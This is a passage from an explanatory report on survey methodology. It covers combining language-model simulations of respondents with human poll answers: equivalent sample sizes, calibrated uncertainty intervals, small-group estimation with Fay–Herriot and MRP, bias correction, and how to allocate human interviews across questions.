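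Giving the model real answers helped substantially only when they came from the same survey. Bang and colleagues repeated the test with 29 recent results from other pollsters or from the previous week's Economist/YouGov poll. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 30 people without real answers, 31 with the other pollsters' results, 33 with the previous week's and 54 with the same survey's. Part of that last gain may come from predicting the peculiarities of one sample rather than public opinion. If a poll happens to contain too many Republicans, its results on ten questions will reflect this, and a model given those results can predict the poll's eleventh result better without predicting public opinion any better. Bang and colleagues list these shared sample and pollster effects among their limitations.

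A related problem is that n + r overstates the pooled estimate's worth when the same people supply both the answers in the prompt and the answers to the target question. The prediction then picks up some of the sample's accidental features, so its error is no longer independent of the sample's error. Giving the model everything, including the small sample's result for the target question, did not reliably solve this. Depending on the model, that approach was worth 0.79 to 1.36 times as much as ordinary pooling with 20 people per question, and 0.77 to 1.19 times as much with 50.

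Bang and colleagues then finalized their procedure and ran it once on two later weekly polls with 126 questions. The best model's predictions were as informative as answers from 33 people, and eleven models together were as informative as 34. Using real answers from the same survey multiplied the models' equivalent sample sizes by 1.5 to 2.5.

### An earlier poll is usually worth more

The most valuable free source was an earlier result for the same question. It was worth 286 people on the 44 questions that the weekly polls had repeated, a median of 12 days apart. The simulators were worth 18 to 86 people on these questions, and pooling any of them with the earlier result raised the total to at most 288. Claude Fable 5.2's prediction was worth 390 people when its prompt included the earlier result. That prediction differed from the earlier percentages by less than 1 point on average, and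 Claude Fable 5.2 was the only one of six models whose improvement was clearly larger than chance.

Suppose a pollster has 100 new interviews on a question that splits respondents 60/40. The standard error is 4.9 points. Pooling the interviews with a simulator's prediction that is as informative as 25 interviews lowers the typical error to 4.4 points, while pooling them with an earlier poll as informative as 286 interviews lowers it to 2.5.

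Old survey results predict current opinion less accurately as opinions change. For the General Social Survey, results from 2016 and 2018 predicted the 2021 and 2022 results as accurately as a poll of 75 people would have. Pooling the old results with a model's predictions raised the equivalent poll size to between 85 and 171 people, although the models may have memorized some of the answers.

Pooling with an earlier poll also understates any real change. If a new poll has 1,000 people and the old result counts as 286 interviews, the new poll gets 78% of the weight, and a true 5-point shift will appear as 3.9 points on average. A pollster who wants the best estimate of today's level may accept that, but one who publishes a trend line should use the new interviews alone.

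### What a bad prediction does to the estimate

The pooled estimate is worth n + r interviews on average across questions, but a pollster usually cares about a particular question. With 100 people, r = 25 and a true 60/40 split, the prediction makes up 20% of the estimate, so 20% of the prediction's error carries into the result. The table shows the results for predictions of different quality. The last column is for a pollster who calculates the margin of error as if there had been 125 interviews, which gives 8.6 points.

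| Model's error on this question | Bias of the pooled estimate | Typical error | Chance that the interval contains the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 0 points | 3.9 points | 97% |
| 10 points | 2 points | 4.4 points | 95% |
| 15 points | 3 points | 4.9 points | 92% |
| 20 points | 4 points | 5.6 points | 88% |
| 30 points | 6 points | 7.2 points | 75% |

The poll alone has a typical error of 4.9 points, so pooling makes the estimate worse once the model misses by more than about 15 points. In general, pooling helps on a question with two options if the model's squared error is below

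θ(1 − θ) × (2/r + 1/n)

With these numbers, that is 0.24 × 0.09 = 0.0216, and its square root is 14.7 points. This is 1.5 times the 9.8-point error typical of a simulator worth 25 people.

Errors that large are not rare. If half of such a simulator's squared error came from the worst tenth of questions, as Bang and colleagues found for Claude Fable 5.2, it would typically miss by about 7 points on nine questions out of ten and by about 22 on the tenth. Pooling would make the estimate slightly better on most questions and noticeably worse on a few. The conversion is rough because the real questions varied in their number of options and in how the answers split, but it shows why a sensible rule for a fifty-question survey may be a poor one for a single important result.

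The small poll offers some protection against a bad prediction. If the poll finds 60% and the model predicts 25%, the 35-point gap is far more than sampling error can explain, and the pollster should drop the prediction. A 15-point gap is ambiguous, since the poll alone has a margin of error of 9.6 points. The pollster should choose the largest acceptable gap before seeing the results. Otherwise, they may be tempted to keep the prediction when it matches what they expected.

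In a poll of 1,000 people, pooling lowers the typical error only from 1.55 points to 1.53, and a 20-point miss by the model moves the estimate by only half a point. The gain from the correction in prediction-powered inference, by contrast, grows with the sample. On opinion questions, the best language model in Wei and Zhu's test increased the effective sample size by an average of 2.8%, or 3 people in a sample of 100 and 28 in a sample of 1,000. Pooling with a simulator worth 25 people adds 25 in either case. On average, then, pooling reduces the error more in polls of up to about 900 people, but only the correction leaves an estimate whose bias doesn't depend on how good the model is.

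### Intervals for a question that nobody has answered

When no people have answered the target question, the simulator's prediction is the whole estimate. A realistic uncertainty interval then has to reflect how large the simulator's errors were on other questions.

The simplest approach is to treat the prediction as a poll of r people. Bang and colleagues counted Claude Fable 5.2's prediction as 23 people, and the resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares. On an evenly split question, such an interval extends about 20 points either way. Three other methods calibrate the interval more formally, using past questions that have both human and simulated answers.

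#### Limiting the number of simulated answers

*How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (Huang, Wu and Wang, 2025) keeps the ordinary confidence interval but limits how many simulated answers go into it. In one example, the true share is 40% and the simulator's long-run average is 60%. With 6 or fewer simulated answers, the interval is too wide to be useful. With 18 or more, it has narrowed around 60% and no longer contains the true share. The right number lies in between, and researchers can use past questions to find it.

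The researcher simulates answers to each past question and builds intervals from the first answer, the first two, and so on. For each number of answers, the failure rate is the share of past questions whose interval doesn't contain the human result. The researcher picks the largest number where the failure rate is at most half the target at that number and every smaller one. For a 95% interval, the limit is 2.5%. The target is halved because the human result is itself a sample estimate. When an interval misses the true share, the human result falls on the far side of the true share, and so outside the interval, only about half the time.

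The method also makes every interval wider, by a fixed factor, than the textbook formula gives. Without this, an interval around a biased simulator's estimate could never reach its target coverage. With few answers, the interval would be wide but no more reliable than the formula's interval for an unbiased source, and with more answers, it would narrow around the biased estimate.

Dividing the selected number by the square of the widening factor gives an estimate of how many people the model represents. Huang and colleagues tested eight models from 2025 or earlier. On 385 American opinion questions, GPT-4o did best, representing about 58 people. A sample of that size has a simple margin of error of about 13 points on an evenly split question. On 412 school mathematics questions, where the models had to predict how many students would answer correctly, all eight represented about 20 people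 or fewer.

This number depends on the simulator's larger errors, because the interval must contain almost all the results, whereas r depends on the average squared error, so the two are not interchangeable. When Bang and colleagues applied a simplified version of the formula to their own data, the result was typically a little over half of r. Changing which of the large errors the formula used made the result almost equal to r or nearly twice r, although the ranking of the models stayed similar.

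Huang and colleagues prove a coverage guarantee that holds for any simulator, however poor, if the new question and the past ones are independent random draws from the same collection. With m past questions, coverage can still fall short of its target by up to √(2/m), even when the human samples are large. They used about 231 questions for calibration, so the theorem guarantees only 86% coverage for an interval labeled 95%. In their tests, the actual coverage was close to the target or above it.

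The interval is also centered on the simulated result, so if a simulator is always 10 points too high, the center is too, and the interval has to be wide enough to include the true value anyway. Because the method deliberately keeps some random noise, two runs on the same question can give visibly different intervals.

#### Shifting and widening by past errors

In *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, Tan and Zrnic (2026) measure the past errors directly. For each past question, they simulate as many answers as they can to remove the noise, then subtract the simulated result from the human one.

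Suppose that on 39 past questions, the human result minus the predicted result ranged from −14 to +6 points, with an average of −3. If the new question resembles the old ones, its difference is equally likely to have any rank among the 40, so the chance that it is the smallest or the largest is 2/40, or 5%. For a new prediction of 55%, adding the smallest and largest past differences therefore gives a 95% interval from 41% to 61%. Adding the average difference gives a best estimate of 52%. The interval extends further below the prediction than above it because the simulator usually predicted too high. This method needs at least 39 past questions to give a 95% interval with finite limits, and at least 19 for a 90% interval.

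This version predicts what a human survey like the past ones would have found. To cover the true share in the population, Tan and Zrnic also allow for sampling error in each past difference, which makes the intervals considerably wider. In artificial data with 100 past questions, the simulator was 5 points too high on average, and its error had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 90% intervals were 48 points wide on average and contained the true share 98.6% of the time. Someone who knew the exact distribution of the errors could have used intervals about 33 points wide.

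The method requires exchangeability, meaning that the past questions and the new one could swap places without changing the probabilities. Tan and Zrnic tested the method on simulated participants that Bisbee and colleagues created with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They used 33 average ratings from the 2016 American National Election Study to calibrate intervals for the same 33 ratings in 2020. The target coverage was 85%, and the calibrated intervals contained the human average in 97% of cases. Their median width was 30 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Intervals that treated the simulated answers as human contained the average in 3% of cases.

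In a second test, GPT-4o predicted approval of the sitting president in 12 Pew surveys between 2017 and 2024, separately for four regions and for each party's supporters. The calibrated intervals contained the human results in all 48 combinations of survey and region, while the uncalibrated ones contained none. But for supporters of the president's own party, the calibrated intervals were 44 points wide on average, although the human results ranged only from about 60% to 85%. For the opposing party's supporters, they were 20 points wide on average, and the human results ranged from 3% to 17%. Using the range of past results, without GPT-4o, would have given narrower intervals for both groups.

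A more accurate simulator would narrow the intervals, but exchangeability is harder to achieve. Pollsters often ask a new question because something unusual has happened, which is when a simulator's past errors are a poor guide. THESEUS missed presidential approval by 2 points and awareness of events in Venezuela by 13. If all the past questions had been like the approval question, the interval for the Venezuela question would have been much too narrow. Tan and Zrnic's method lets researchers give more weight to the most relevant past questions, and they prove that coverage declines gradually as the questions become less alike. The size of that decline depends on the new question's error, which nobody can measure without the missing human answers.

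All of these guarantees are averages over questions. A method whose intervals are right 99% of the time on nine questions out of ten and 59% of the time on the tenth still has 95% coverage, but someone who needs an answer to the tenth question would not know that its interval is less reliable.

#### When there are a few human answers

Tan and Zrnic also describe a method for small human samples. The researcher constructs one interval from the human answers and another from the simulated ones, each with half the permitted error rate, and keeps only the values inside both. This can narrow the interval with 20 people but often widens it with 100. On a 60/40 question, the 97.5% interval from 100 people extends 11.0 points either way, compared with 9.6 for the usual 95% interval. Unless the simulated interval cuts off part of that range, the result is wider than the interval from the human answers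 alone.

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Learning a Size-Weight Frontier for Synthetic-Augmented Inference*, average the human and simulated answers together, giving each human answer a weight of 1 and each simulated answer a smaller weight. For each possible weight on the simulated answers, they use past questions to find the largest number of simulated answers that still gives the intended coverage. The researcher can then choose the combination of weight and number that gives the narrowest intervals. With no human answers, the method reduces to Huang and colleagues' earlier one.

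A test of the method on 235 questions from the World Values Survey used simulated answers from GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini. The intervals reached their 90% coverage target. When the simulated answers had enough weight, the intervals were 42% to 53% narrower than those from human answers alone with 10 or 30 people, and 34% to 44% narrower with 50.

Those reductions look much larger than a few dozen extra respondents could provide, partly because the human-only intervals they are measured against are so wide. Huang and Wang used a very cautious formula that guarantees coverage in samples of any size. On their answer scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the formula's margin for 10 people is more than 1.9 even if everyone gives the same answer, so the human-only interval usually covers the entire scale. For 50 people whose answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the cautious margin is about 0.58, while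 the ordinary 90% margin is 0.14. Reducing the cautious margin by 44% leaves 0.33, still more than twice the ordinary one.

With about 141 past questions and the 20 nonzero weights tested, the theoretical guarantee is again weaker than the label: it ensures only 69% coverage for an interval labeled 90%, though actual coverage was higher. The guarantee also requires past and future questions to come from the same collection. An ordinary poll of 50 people has a 95% margin of error of 14 points on an evenly split question, and that margin doesn't depend on how the model performed on other questions.

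## Estimating the views of small groups

A national poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, but it may include only 25 members of a group that makes up 2.5% of the population. If 60% of the group would say yes, the margin of error for the group is about 19 points, so the poll could easily show anything from 41% to 79%. A simulator as informative as a few dozen respondents would barely change the national estimate, but it could more than double the information about the group. But simulators have done badly on groups. Verasight's errors were much larger for each party's supporters than for the country as a whole, and Pew's digital twins were especially error-prone for Republicans and Black adults.

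### Borrowing strength from other groups

Statisticians worked on estimates for small groups long before language models existed. Rao and Rao (2026), in *Inferential Issues in Model-based Small Area Estimation*, define a small area as a subpopulation with too few respondents for a reliable direct estimate, one based only on their own answers. An area can be a place or a demographic group. The usual way to improve the estimate is to "borrow strength" from other areas through a model that links them.

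Opinion researchers' best-known method for estimating the views of small groups is multilevel regression with poststratification (MRP), which Gelman and Little proposed in 1997. As Buttice and Highton (2013) explain in *How Does Multilevel Regression and Poststratification Perform with Conventional National Surveys?*, a researcher studying American states first fits a regression that predicts each respondent's answer from personal traits such as age and race, the person's state, and a known fact about the state, such as its presidential vote. The regression treats the remaining differences between states as draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width from the data. As a result, the fewer respondents a state has, the more the regression pulls its estimate away from their answers and toward what the state's region and past vote would predict.

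In the second step, poststratification, the researcher takes the regression's predicted share for each type of person in a state and averages these shares, weighting each by the census count of that type. If 30% of a state's adults have a degree, and the predictions are 62% for them and 48% for everyone else, the state's estimate is 0.3 × 62 + 0.7 × 48 = 52.2%. *Bayesian estimation methods for survey data* (2023) describes the same procedure for demographic subgroups.

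MRP's record is mixed. An influential 2009 study by Lax and Phillips concluded that about 1,400 respondents were enough for respectable estimates of state opinion, but it covered only two questions. Buttice and Highton tested 89 questions with national samples of about 1,500 people and found that accuracy varied widely. In a note on Andrew Gelman's blog, they added that a researcher who doesn't know the true values cannot easily tell from a single national sample whether the estimates are good. Pew Research Center notes in *Comparing MRP to raking for online opt-in polls* that the method is also laborious, because every question needs its own model.

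The Fay–Herriot estimator, which dates from 1979, needs only each group's result and not the individual answers. It averages that result with a model's prediction for the group:

γ × group's own result + (1 − γ) × prediction, where γ = σ²/(σ² + ψ)

Here ψ is the sampling variance of the group's own result, and σ² is the average squared distance between the true group values and the predictions. If both are known, the mean squared error of the estimate is γψ. With 25 people and a 60/40 split, ψ is 96 squared points. If the predictions typically miss by 6 points, σ² is 36 and γ is 27%. The typical error falls from 9.8 points to 5.1.

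This rule is equivalent to the one for pooling a poll with a simulator. On a 60/40 question, a prediction that typically misses by 6 points carries as much information as 67 respondents, so the answers of a group of 25 get a weight of 25/(25 + 67), which is also 27%. The main difference is that Fay and Herriot's method estimates σ² from the groups in the survey itself, while a pollster uses past questions to estimate how many respondents the simulator is equivalent to. With only a few groups, σ² is hard to estimate, and some methods can return zero, which would make the estimator ignore the group's own answers.

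Fay and Herriot made the predictions with a linear regression, but Rao and Rao describe recent work that uses random forests, and a simulator could serve the same purpose. Whichever method is used, the prediction is most harmful for the most unusual groups. *Horseshoe Priors for Spatial Small Area Estimation* (2026) explains that the estimator cannot distinguish an unusual group from a noisy result, so it pulls the estimates for any two groups with the same sampling variance toward their predictions by the same fraction. In the example, if a group's true share was 30 points from the prediction, its estimate would be off by about 22 points on average.

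### From the overall result to the group

Bang and colleagues tested simulators on twenty groups of American voters, defined by demographics, party, ideology and 2024 vote. They used the same 246 questions from five weekly Economist/YouGov polls as in their tests of putting real answers in the prompt. The simplest way to predict a group's result is to assume that it matches the overall result. On average, this was as accurate as surveying 15 group members. Without any real results, the eleven GPT and Claude models were as accurate as surveying between 6 and 27.

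The researchers then put each question's overall result in the prompt and asked for the twenty group results. The score of the best model, Claude Fable 5.2, rose from 27 to 163 group members, and GPT-6.1 Sol's rose from 17 to 130. Even the score of GPT-6 Luna, the weakest of the eleven, rose from 6 to 36.

Most of this improvement comes from adding a predicted difference to a real result, as in the example of the two senators. Suppose a poll finds that 52% of all voters support a policy, while a simulator predicts 60% for all voters and 72% for voters under 30. Adding the predicted 12-point difference to the poll result gives an estimate of 64% for voters under 30, which is correct if the simulator is 8 points too high for both groups. Across the eleven models, the correlation between errors for groups and errors for all voters ranged from 0.68 to 0.89. By the formula for related questions,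 correlations in this range should make the predictions worth 1.6 to 4.7 times as much, and the measured range was 1.9 to 4.9. This adjustment alone raised the value of Claude Fable 5.2's predictions to 116 group members. The value rose further, to 163, when the model was given the overall result before predicting the groups.

A pollster who makes the adjustment by hand should request estimates for the group and the whole population together. In a second dataset, which covered only party groups, requesting them separately reduced the adjusted worth of Claude Fable 5.2 from 99 to 65, because the errors in the two estimates matched less closely.

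*Wrong Together* (Zerhoudi, 2026) found similar cancellation between countries, using six mostly older models and 60 questions from international surveys. The models' shared error made up 58% of their total squared error, and about two thirds of that shared part was the same in every country. Zerhoudi measured the models' average error on each question in seven countries and subtracted it from their predictions for five others, which reduced the average miss from 19.4 points to 12.9. Subtracting errors measured on unrelated questions made the predictions worse. The correction helped most on questions where the error had been similar across the first seven countries, which a researcher can check before using it.

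### Comparisons with other methods

The gain would matter less if ordinary statistics could achieve it from the overall result, without a language model. Bang and colleagues therefore tried several alternatives, including a hierarchical model, which pools information across groups much as the first step of MRP does. They also trained a machine-learning model on group results from other questions. The table shows how many group members each method was worth on average.

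| Basis of the group estimate | Worth |
|---|---|
| Overall result, used for every group | 15 |
| Hierarchical model, no simulator | 16 |
| Machine-learning model, no simulator | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no real results | 27 |
| Overall result plus Claude Fable 5.2's predicted difference | 116 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result in its prompt | 163 |
| Best method without a simulator, plus 25 real group members | 46 |
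| Claude Fable 5.2 with the overall result, plus 25 real group members | 186 |

The last two rows use the Fay–Herriot weight. On a question that splits 60/40, a sample of 46 people has a typical error of 7.2 points, and a sample of 186 has a typical error of 3.6 points.

The comparison leaves out MRP, the method a careful pollster would probably use, because MRP requires individual answers and Bang and colleagues had access only to published tables. An MRP model with good predictors, such as each respondent's party and past vote, might do much better than the two alternatives they tested. The table shows what a simulator adds for someone working from published results. A polling firm with its own data would have to run its own comparison with MRP.

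For men and women, the overall result alone was as accurate as a survey of 179 group members, while the best simulator without it was only as accurate as a survey of 34. They usually answer so similarly that assuming no difference is nearly right, whereas a simulator without the overall result can get the level of support wrong for everybody. With the overall result in its prompt, Claude Fable 5.2 was more accurate than the overall result alone for every kind of group. But it had much less room for improvement with men and women, so a pollster should find out how far a group usually differs from the population before paying for a simulation.

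The overall result also has to be accurate, because any sampling error in it carries over into the group estimates. The weekly polls had between 1,381 and 3,166 respondents. If the group prediction shifts by the same amount as the overall result, the figure of 163 would fall to about 150 with a poll of 1,000 people and to about 95 with a poll of 200.

### When most of the estimate comes from the model

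Pooling answers from 25 real group members with a prediction worth 163 respondents gives the prediction 87% of the weight (163/188) and the members' answers only 13%. This differs in degree from the Fay–Herriot example above, where the model already had 73% of the weight. But a researcher can inspect a regression to see which traits produced a prediction, and, as Mozer notes, it is harder to find out where and why a black-box model goes wrong.

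With these weights, pooling gives a lower average squared error than ignoring the model as long as the model's prediction is at least as accurate as a sample of 19 members of the group. On a 60/40 question, a prediction that just meets this threshold typically misses by about 11 points. A simulator can therefore be much less accurate for one group than it is on average and still improve the estimate.

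The margin of error is much more sensitive to how many respondents the prediction is counted as. A pollster who treats the pooled estimate as if it came from 188 people will publish a margin of 7 points. If the prediction is worth only 40 members of this group, the margin should be about 13 points.

The group's own answers are also too few to reveal most large errors. Suppose the model's prediction is off by 20 points, which puts the pooled estimate off by 17. The typical sampling error for 25 people is almost 10 points, so a reasonable rule would drop the prediction only if it differed from their result by more than about 21 points. Slightly less than half of such samples would differ by that much.

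The overall result also doesn't help to detect a change confined to a small group. If opinion in a group that makes up 2.5% of the population moves by 20 points and nobody else changes their mind, the overall result moves by half a point. The simulator's predicted difference reflects what people wrote about the group before the model's training ended, so the estimate will stay close to the group's old position. This method is therefore a poor choice for a survey commissioned because a group's views may have changed.

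Combining a simulator's predictions with a small number of interviews is easier to defend for a table of twenty groups in a routine poll, where the question resembles earlier ones and no single group's result is the main finding. The pollster can test the simulator on past surveys that interviewed several hundred members of each group, and use its accuracy for each group to set the weight of that group's prediction. If a school board plans to change its services based on what 25 immigrant parents said, or a newspaper plans a headline about young Black men, it is better to interview more members of the group. With 100 members interviewed, the prediction's weight falls to 62%, and a large error becomes much easier to notice.

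### How far the results extend

The main group results come from one pollster in the weeks around one American election. Bang and colleagues repeated the test on two later reports from the same pollster, where adding the overall result to the prompt made the eleven models' predictions worth 3.7 to 9.8 times as much. They also tested results for Democrats, Republicans and independents from the newer polls, which came from several pollsters. In that test, Claude Fable 5.2's predictions were worth 35 group members without the overall result and 128 with it. Predictions from the three smallest open models were worth only 3 to 9 even with the overall result, less than using that result as the prediction for each group, which was worth 11.

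Claude Fable 5.2 reached 491 with the arithmetic adjustment on twenty groups from the General Social Survey, but it may have memorized some of the survey's results. Nearly all the evidence concerns American groups that pollsters report on regularly.

The figure of 163 is also an average over very different groups. The same procedure was worth 103 respondents for Black voters and 118 for Hispanic voters. Even these groups are large compared with a sample of 25, since the weekly poll interviews about 170 Black voters and 200 Hispanic voters. These results don't establish that a simulator is worth 163 farm workers or 163 recent immigrants.

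Models may have little information about populations that are less visible online. Claude Fable 5.2 did worst on the African, Latin American and global survey collections, and Bang and colleagues recommend full human samples in such cases. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) suggests one way that predictions fail. The researchers asked seven open models for the distribution of answers in different countries, then replaced the country's name with a random one. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the average similarity to the real answers was 0.765 with the right country and 0.764 with the wrong one, so it was apparently giving much the same answer whichever country was named.

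Fine-tuning on the World Values Survey raised these figures to 0.812 and 0.787, so the country's name now made a small difference. All the models' answers still varied less between countries than people's did. On questions absent from the training data, the models' accuracy for African countries dropped sharply, particularly for Egypt and Tunisia. These are small, older models, but the same fault would be hard to see in a newer one. If a simulator predicts almost no difference between a group and everyone else, the adjusted estimate will be close to the overall result, so it will look plausible even if it is badly wrong.

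Training on more survey data could reduce the problem. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) reports consistent improvements for subpopulations of different sizes, including some not in the training data. It does not establish when the predictions would fail for a new group, which a pollster would most need to know.

### One correction for everyone, or one for each group

The same difficulty arises when a pollster simulates individuals and corrects the predictions with prediction-powered inference. Suppose the simulator overstates the yes share by 12 points in a group that makes up 2.5% of the sample, and by 2 points among everyone else. The average overstatement is 0.025 × 12 + 0.975 × 2 = 2.25 points. Subtracting this average from every prediction nearly fixes the national estimate but leaves the group's estimate almost 10 points too high.

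The difference between the group and everyone else stays wrong by 12 − 2 = 10 points however large the survey is, as in the earlier example of an experiment with two messages. Adding a simulator's predicted difference to the overall result also applies a single correction to everyone, so it leaves any error specific to the group. In Zerhoudi's data, 21% of the models' total squared error was shared by all six models but varied from country to country. Comparing the models cannot reveal that part of the error, and a correction based on other countries cannot remove it.

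Correcting each group's estimate with its own members' answers removes the bias, but with 25 people it brings back the noise that the pollster was trying to reduce. By Mani and colleagues' threshold, a tuned correction with 25 people lowers the variance only if the predictions and answers correlate above 0.21. GPT-5's gain on opinion questions implied a correlation of about 0.17, at which the correction would slightly increase the variance. The correlation is often even lower within a group, because predictions that capture differences between groups may not capture differences among a group's members. Wei and Zhu warn that good overall accuracy can hide weak predictions for a small group, and that in very small groups the corrections become unstable and the usual confidence intervals become unreliable.

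As a compromise, pollsters can estimate each group's error separately, then pull that estimate toward the average error for all groups. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (2025) develops such a method for problems with many groups. In the simplest version, with predicted shares and the Fay–Herriot weight, this is the same as pooling the group's own answers with the adjusted prediction. If that prediction counts as much as 116 people, the error measured among the 25 group members gets a weight of 25/141, or 18%, and the average error gets the rest. In the example with errors of 12 and 2 points, the pollster would subtract about 4 points from the group's prediction on average, leaving it 8 points too high. With 200 group members, the weight would be 63%, and the remaining error would be between 3 and 4 points.

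## Deciding where to spend human interviews

A survey budget pays for a limited number of interviews, so extra interviews with a small group leave fewer for everyone else. If respondents don't all have to answer the same questions, a pollster can also choose to ask 200 people one question and 100 people another. Simulated answers can inform that choice, because a question whose answers a simulator predicts well needs fewer human respondents for the same precision.

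### Which questions need the most people

With the best tuning weight and a very large auxiliary file, a corrected estimate has a variance of A/n, where n is the number of people who answer the question. A is the variance per person that remains after the correction, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan call the question's rectification difficulty. One more interview lowers the variance by about A/n². If this reduction is larger for one question than for another, moving an interview to that question lowers the total variance. The total is therefore lowest when the reductions are equal, which happens when each question's number of interviews is proportional to the square root of its A.

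Suppose two questions have leftover variances of 0.20 and 0.05, and the pollster can afford 300 interviews. With 150 interviews for each question, the variances of the two estimates add up to 0.25/150 = 0.00167. The square roots of 0.20 and 0.05 are in the ratio 2 to 1, so the rule gives the questions 200 and 100 interviews. The sum of the variances then falls by 10%, to 0.0010 + 0.0005 = 0.0015. The standard error falls from 3.7 points to 3.2 on the harder question and rises from 1.8 to 2.2 on the easier one.

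The full rule also includes each question's importance, w, and its cost per answer, c, and makes n proportional to √(wA/c). A question that matters four times as much gets twice as many interviews. Because the rule minimizes squared error in percentage points, a pollster who needs a good estimate of a rare behavior has to give that question extra weight. If about 5% of people do something, the variance is typically about 0.05, and a standard error of 2.2 points is large compared with 5%.

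The gain from unequal allocation depends on how much the leftover variances differ. If half the questions in a poll split 50/50, the other half split 70/30, and the simulator doesn't help, the variances are 0.25 and 0.21, and the best division of interviews cuts the total by only 0.2%. The rule is therefore most useful for questionnaires that mix evenly split opinions with rare behaviors, or that mix yes/no questions with rating scales. According to *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026), the same leftover variance determines the best sampling rates when a pollster divides the interviews for one question between different kinds of people.

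### Predicting the leftover variance

The pollster has to divide the interviews before anyone has answered, when the leftover variances are still unknown. Ye and Yoganarasimhan predict them from past surveys. For each old question, they calculate the leftover variance from the human and simulated answers. They then convert the question's wording and answer options into a list of numbers, using a model that gives similar texts similar numbers. Finally, they fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of the leftover variance from these lists. The regression can then make predictions for questions that nobody has answered.

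They tested this on the 68 questions from Twin-2K-500 and the 133 from the Cooperative Election Study, always predicting for families of questions that were not used to fit the regression. The table shows the reduction in mean squared error compared with a survey that used no simulator and gave every question the same number of interviews.

| Method | Twin-2K-500 | Cooperative Election Study |
|---|---|---|
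| Correction, equal interviews | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Correction, interviews divided by predicted variance | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| Correction, interviews divided by actual variance | 14.5% | 17.1% |

Most of the improvement came from the allocation, and much of that improvement is possible without a language model. In Twin-2K-500, dividing the interviews according to the actual variance of people's answers, with no simulated answers, reduced the error by 10.5%. The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the original version of this rule in 1934. A pollster would not know the exact variances in advance, but can often guess them well from the answer format and the likely split.

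In the political survey, part of the gain came from the scoring. Ye and Yoganarasimhan gave 40 main questions equal weight and divided each one's weight among its parts. A question with no parts therefore counted nine times as much as one part of a nine-part question. Even if the simulator were useless, the square-root rule would give the undivided question three times as many interviews as that part, whereas the equal split gave both the same number.

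Errors in the predicted variances make the survey less precise but don't bias its results. If every prediction is too high by the same factor, the allocation doesn't change. If some are too high and others too low by up to a factor of two, the total variance can be up to 12.5% above the minimum. In Twin-2K-500, equal allocation gave a variance about 13% above the minimum, so errors that large could erase the whole gain over equal allocation. The actual predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.5, which Ye and Yoganarasimhan estimate raised the variance by about 4%.

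Variances calculated from earlier waves of the same questions worked better than the regression's predictions and cut the error by 14.1%. With about 29 answers per question, using the first 10 as a pilot to estimate the variances made the error 4.6% higher than with equal interviews and no simulator. A pilot of 20 answers reduced the error by 8.7%, but by then two thirds of the interviews had already been divided equally. Whatever the source of the variances, every question needs a minimum number of interviews. In the political survey, the ideal division would have given one question 105 people and another only 6, too few for a usable margin of error.

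A pollster who pools predictions with human responses, instead of using the responses to correct the predictions, can count each prediction as a number of interviews already done. For example, a simulator's prediction for a new question might be as informative as 28 interviews, and a recent poll's prediction for a repeated question as informative as 286. If answers to the two questions vary equally, the best way to divide 300 interviews is 279 for the new question and 21 for the repeated one.

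### Training the model or correcting it

A pollster can use human answers to train the simulator or to correct it, but can't use the same answer for both without cross-fitting, which rotates answers between the two uses. Krsteski and colleagues divided 1,000 answers about daily food intake between training and correction, with training shares from 10% to 80%, and repeated the experiment 100 times. The estimate was closest to the truth when 20% of the answers were used for training. Larger training shares increased the effective sample size more, but also led to larger errors and more uncertain results. Krsteski and colleagues recommend using 60% to 80% of the answers for correction.

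Training the simulator on some of the human answers leaves fewer for the correction. Under the variance formula, training that uses 20% of the answers must reduce the leftover variance by more than 20% to be worthwhile. For a simulator whose predictions had a correlation of 0.2 with people's answers before training, the correlation would have to rise above 0.48. If training used 80% of the answers, the correlation would have to exceed 0.90. Few simulators have come close to even 0.48 on opinion questions.

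Ye (2025), in *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify*, decides how to split human interviews between fine-tuning and correction by measuring how quickly the model improves as its training data grows. Ye also trains the model to minimize only the variance of its errors, instead of the usual mean squared error, because the correction removes the bias that mean squared error includes.

Cross-fitting largely avoids the trade-off but requires several training runs, which can be costly with a language model. Training on earlier surveys also leaves all the new answers available for correction. Krsteski and colleagues recommend training on every answer only when the aim is to build a simulator for later use, such as asking follow-up questions. The pollster then has no unused answers for measuring the simulator's error.

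### Asking every question or half of them

Real answers to some questions make a simulator's predictions for other questions more accurate, so one option is to ask people half the questionnaire and simulate the rest. Bang and colleagues compared this with asking every question, on a budget of 50 interviews per question. Asking 50 people every question and pooling their answers with Claude Fable 5.2's predictions was equivalent to interviewing 81 people per question, so the predictions added the equivalent of 31 interviews.

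The alternative was to ask 100 people half the questions and put their answers in the prompt for the other half. The questions that people answered were then worth 100 + 31 = 131. The others were worth only about 50, because the real answers had raised the worth of the model's predictions by 19. The plain average of 131 and 50 is about 90, but squared error is proportional to one divided by the worth, so the errors have to be averaged instead:

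2 / (1/131 + 1/50) ≈ 72

Asking only half the questions loses more accuracy on the unasked half than it gains on the other. Asking every question did better with all six simulators tested, at 63 to 81 people compared with 30 to 72 for asking half.

A questionnaire may still be too long for any one person. A split questionnaire solves this by giving each respondent a random subset of the questions. For example, a pollster can divide 60 questions into four blocks of 15 and give each respondent two blocks at random. With 100 respondents, each question gets about 50 answers, and each person answers only 30 of the 60 questions. Every respondent should also answer the questions needed for weighting and for the simulator's profile.

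Every pair of blocks needs to go to some respondents, or the pollster won't be able to see how answers in those two blocks are related. Four blocks make six pairs, so each pair would go to only about 17 of the 100 people. The pollster could still estimate the share who choose each answer, but 17 people are too few for studying relationships between questions in different blocks. Simulated answers can't safely make up for the shortage, because they may distort those relationships.

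This comparison is based on the number of answers, not the number of people. If recruiting someone costs much more than asking them another 30 questions, interviewing 50 people who answer everything costs less than interviewing 100 who each answer half, and both give 50 answers per question. Splitting the questionnaire makes sense when the full version is so long that people would refuse, quit or answer carelessly.

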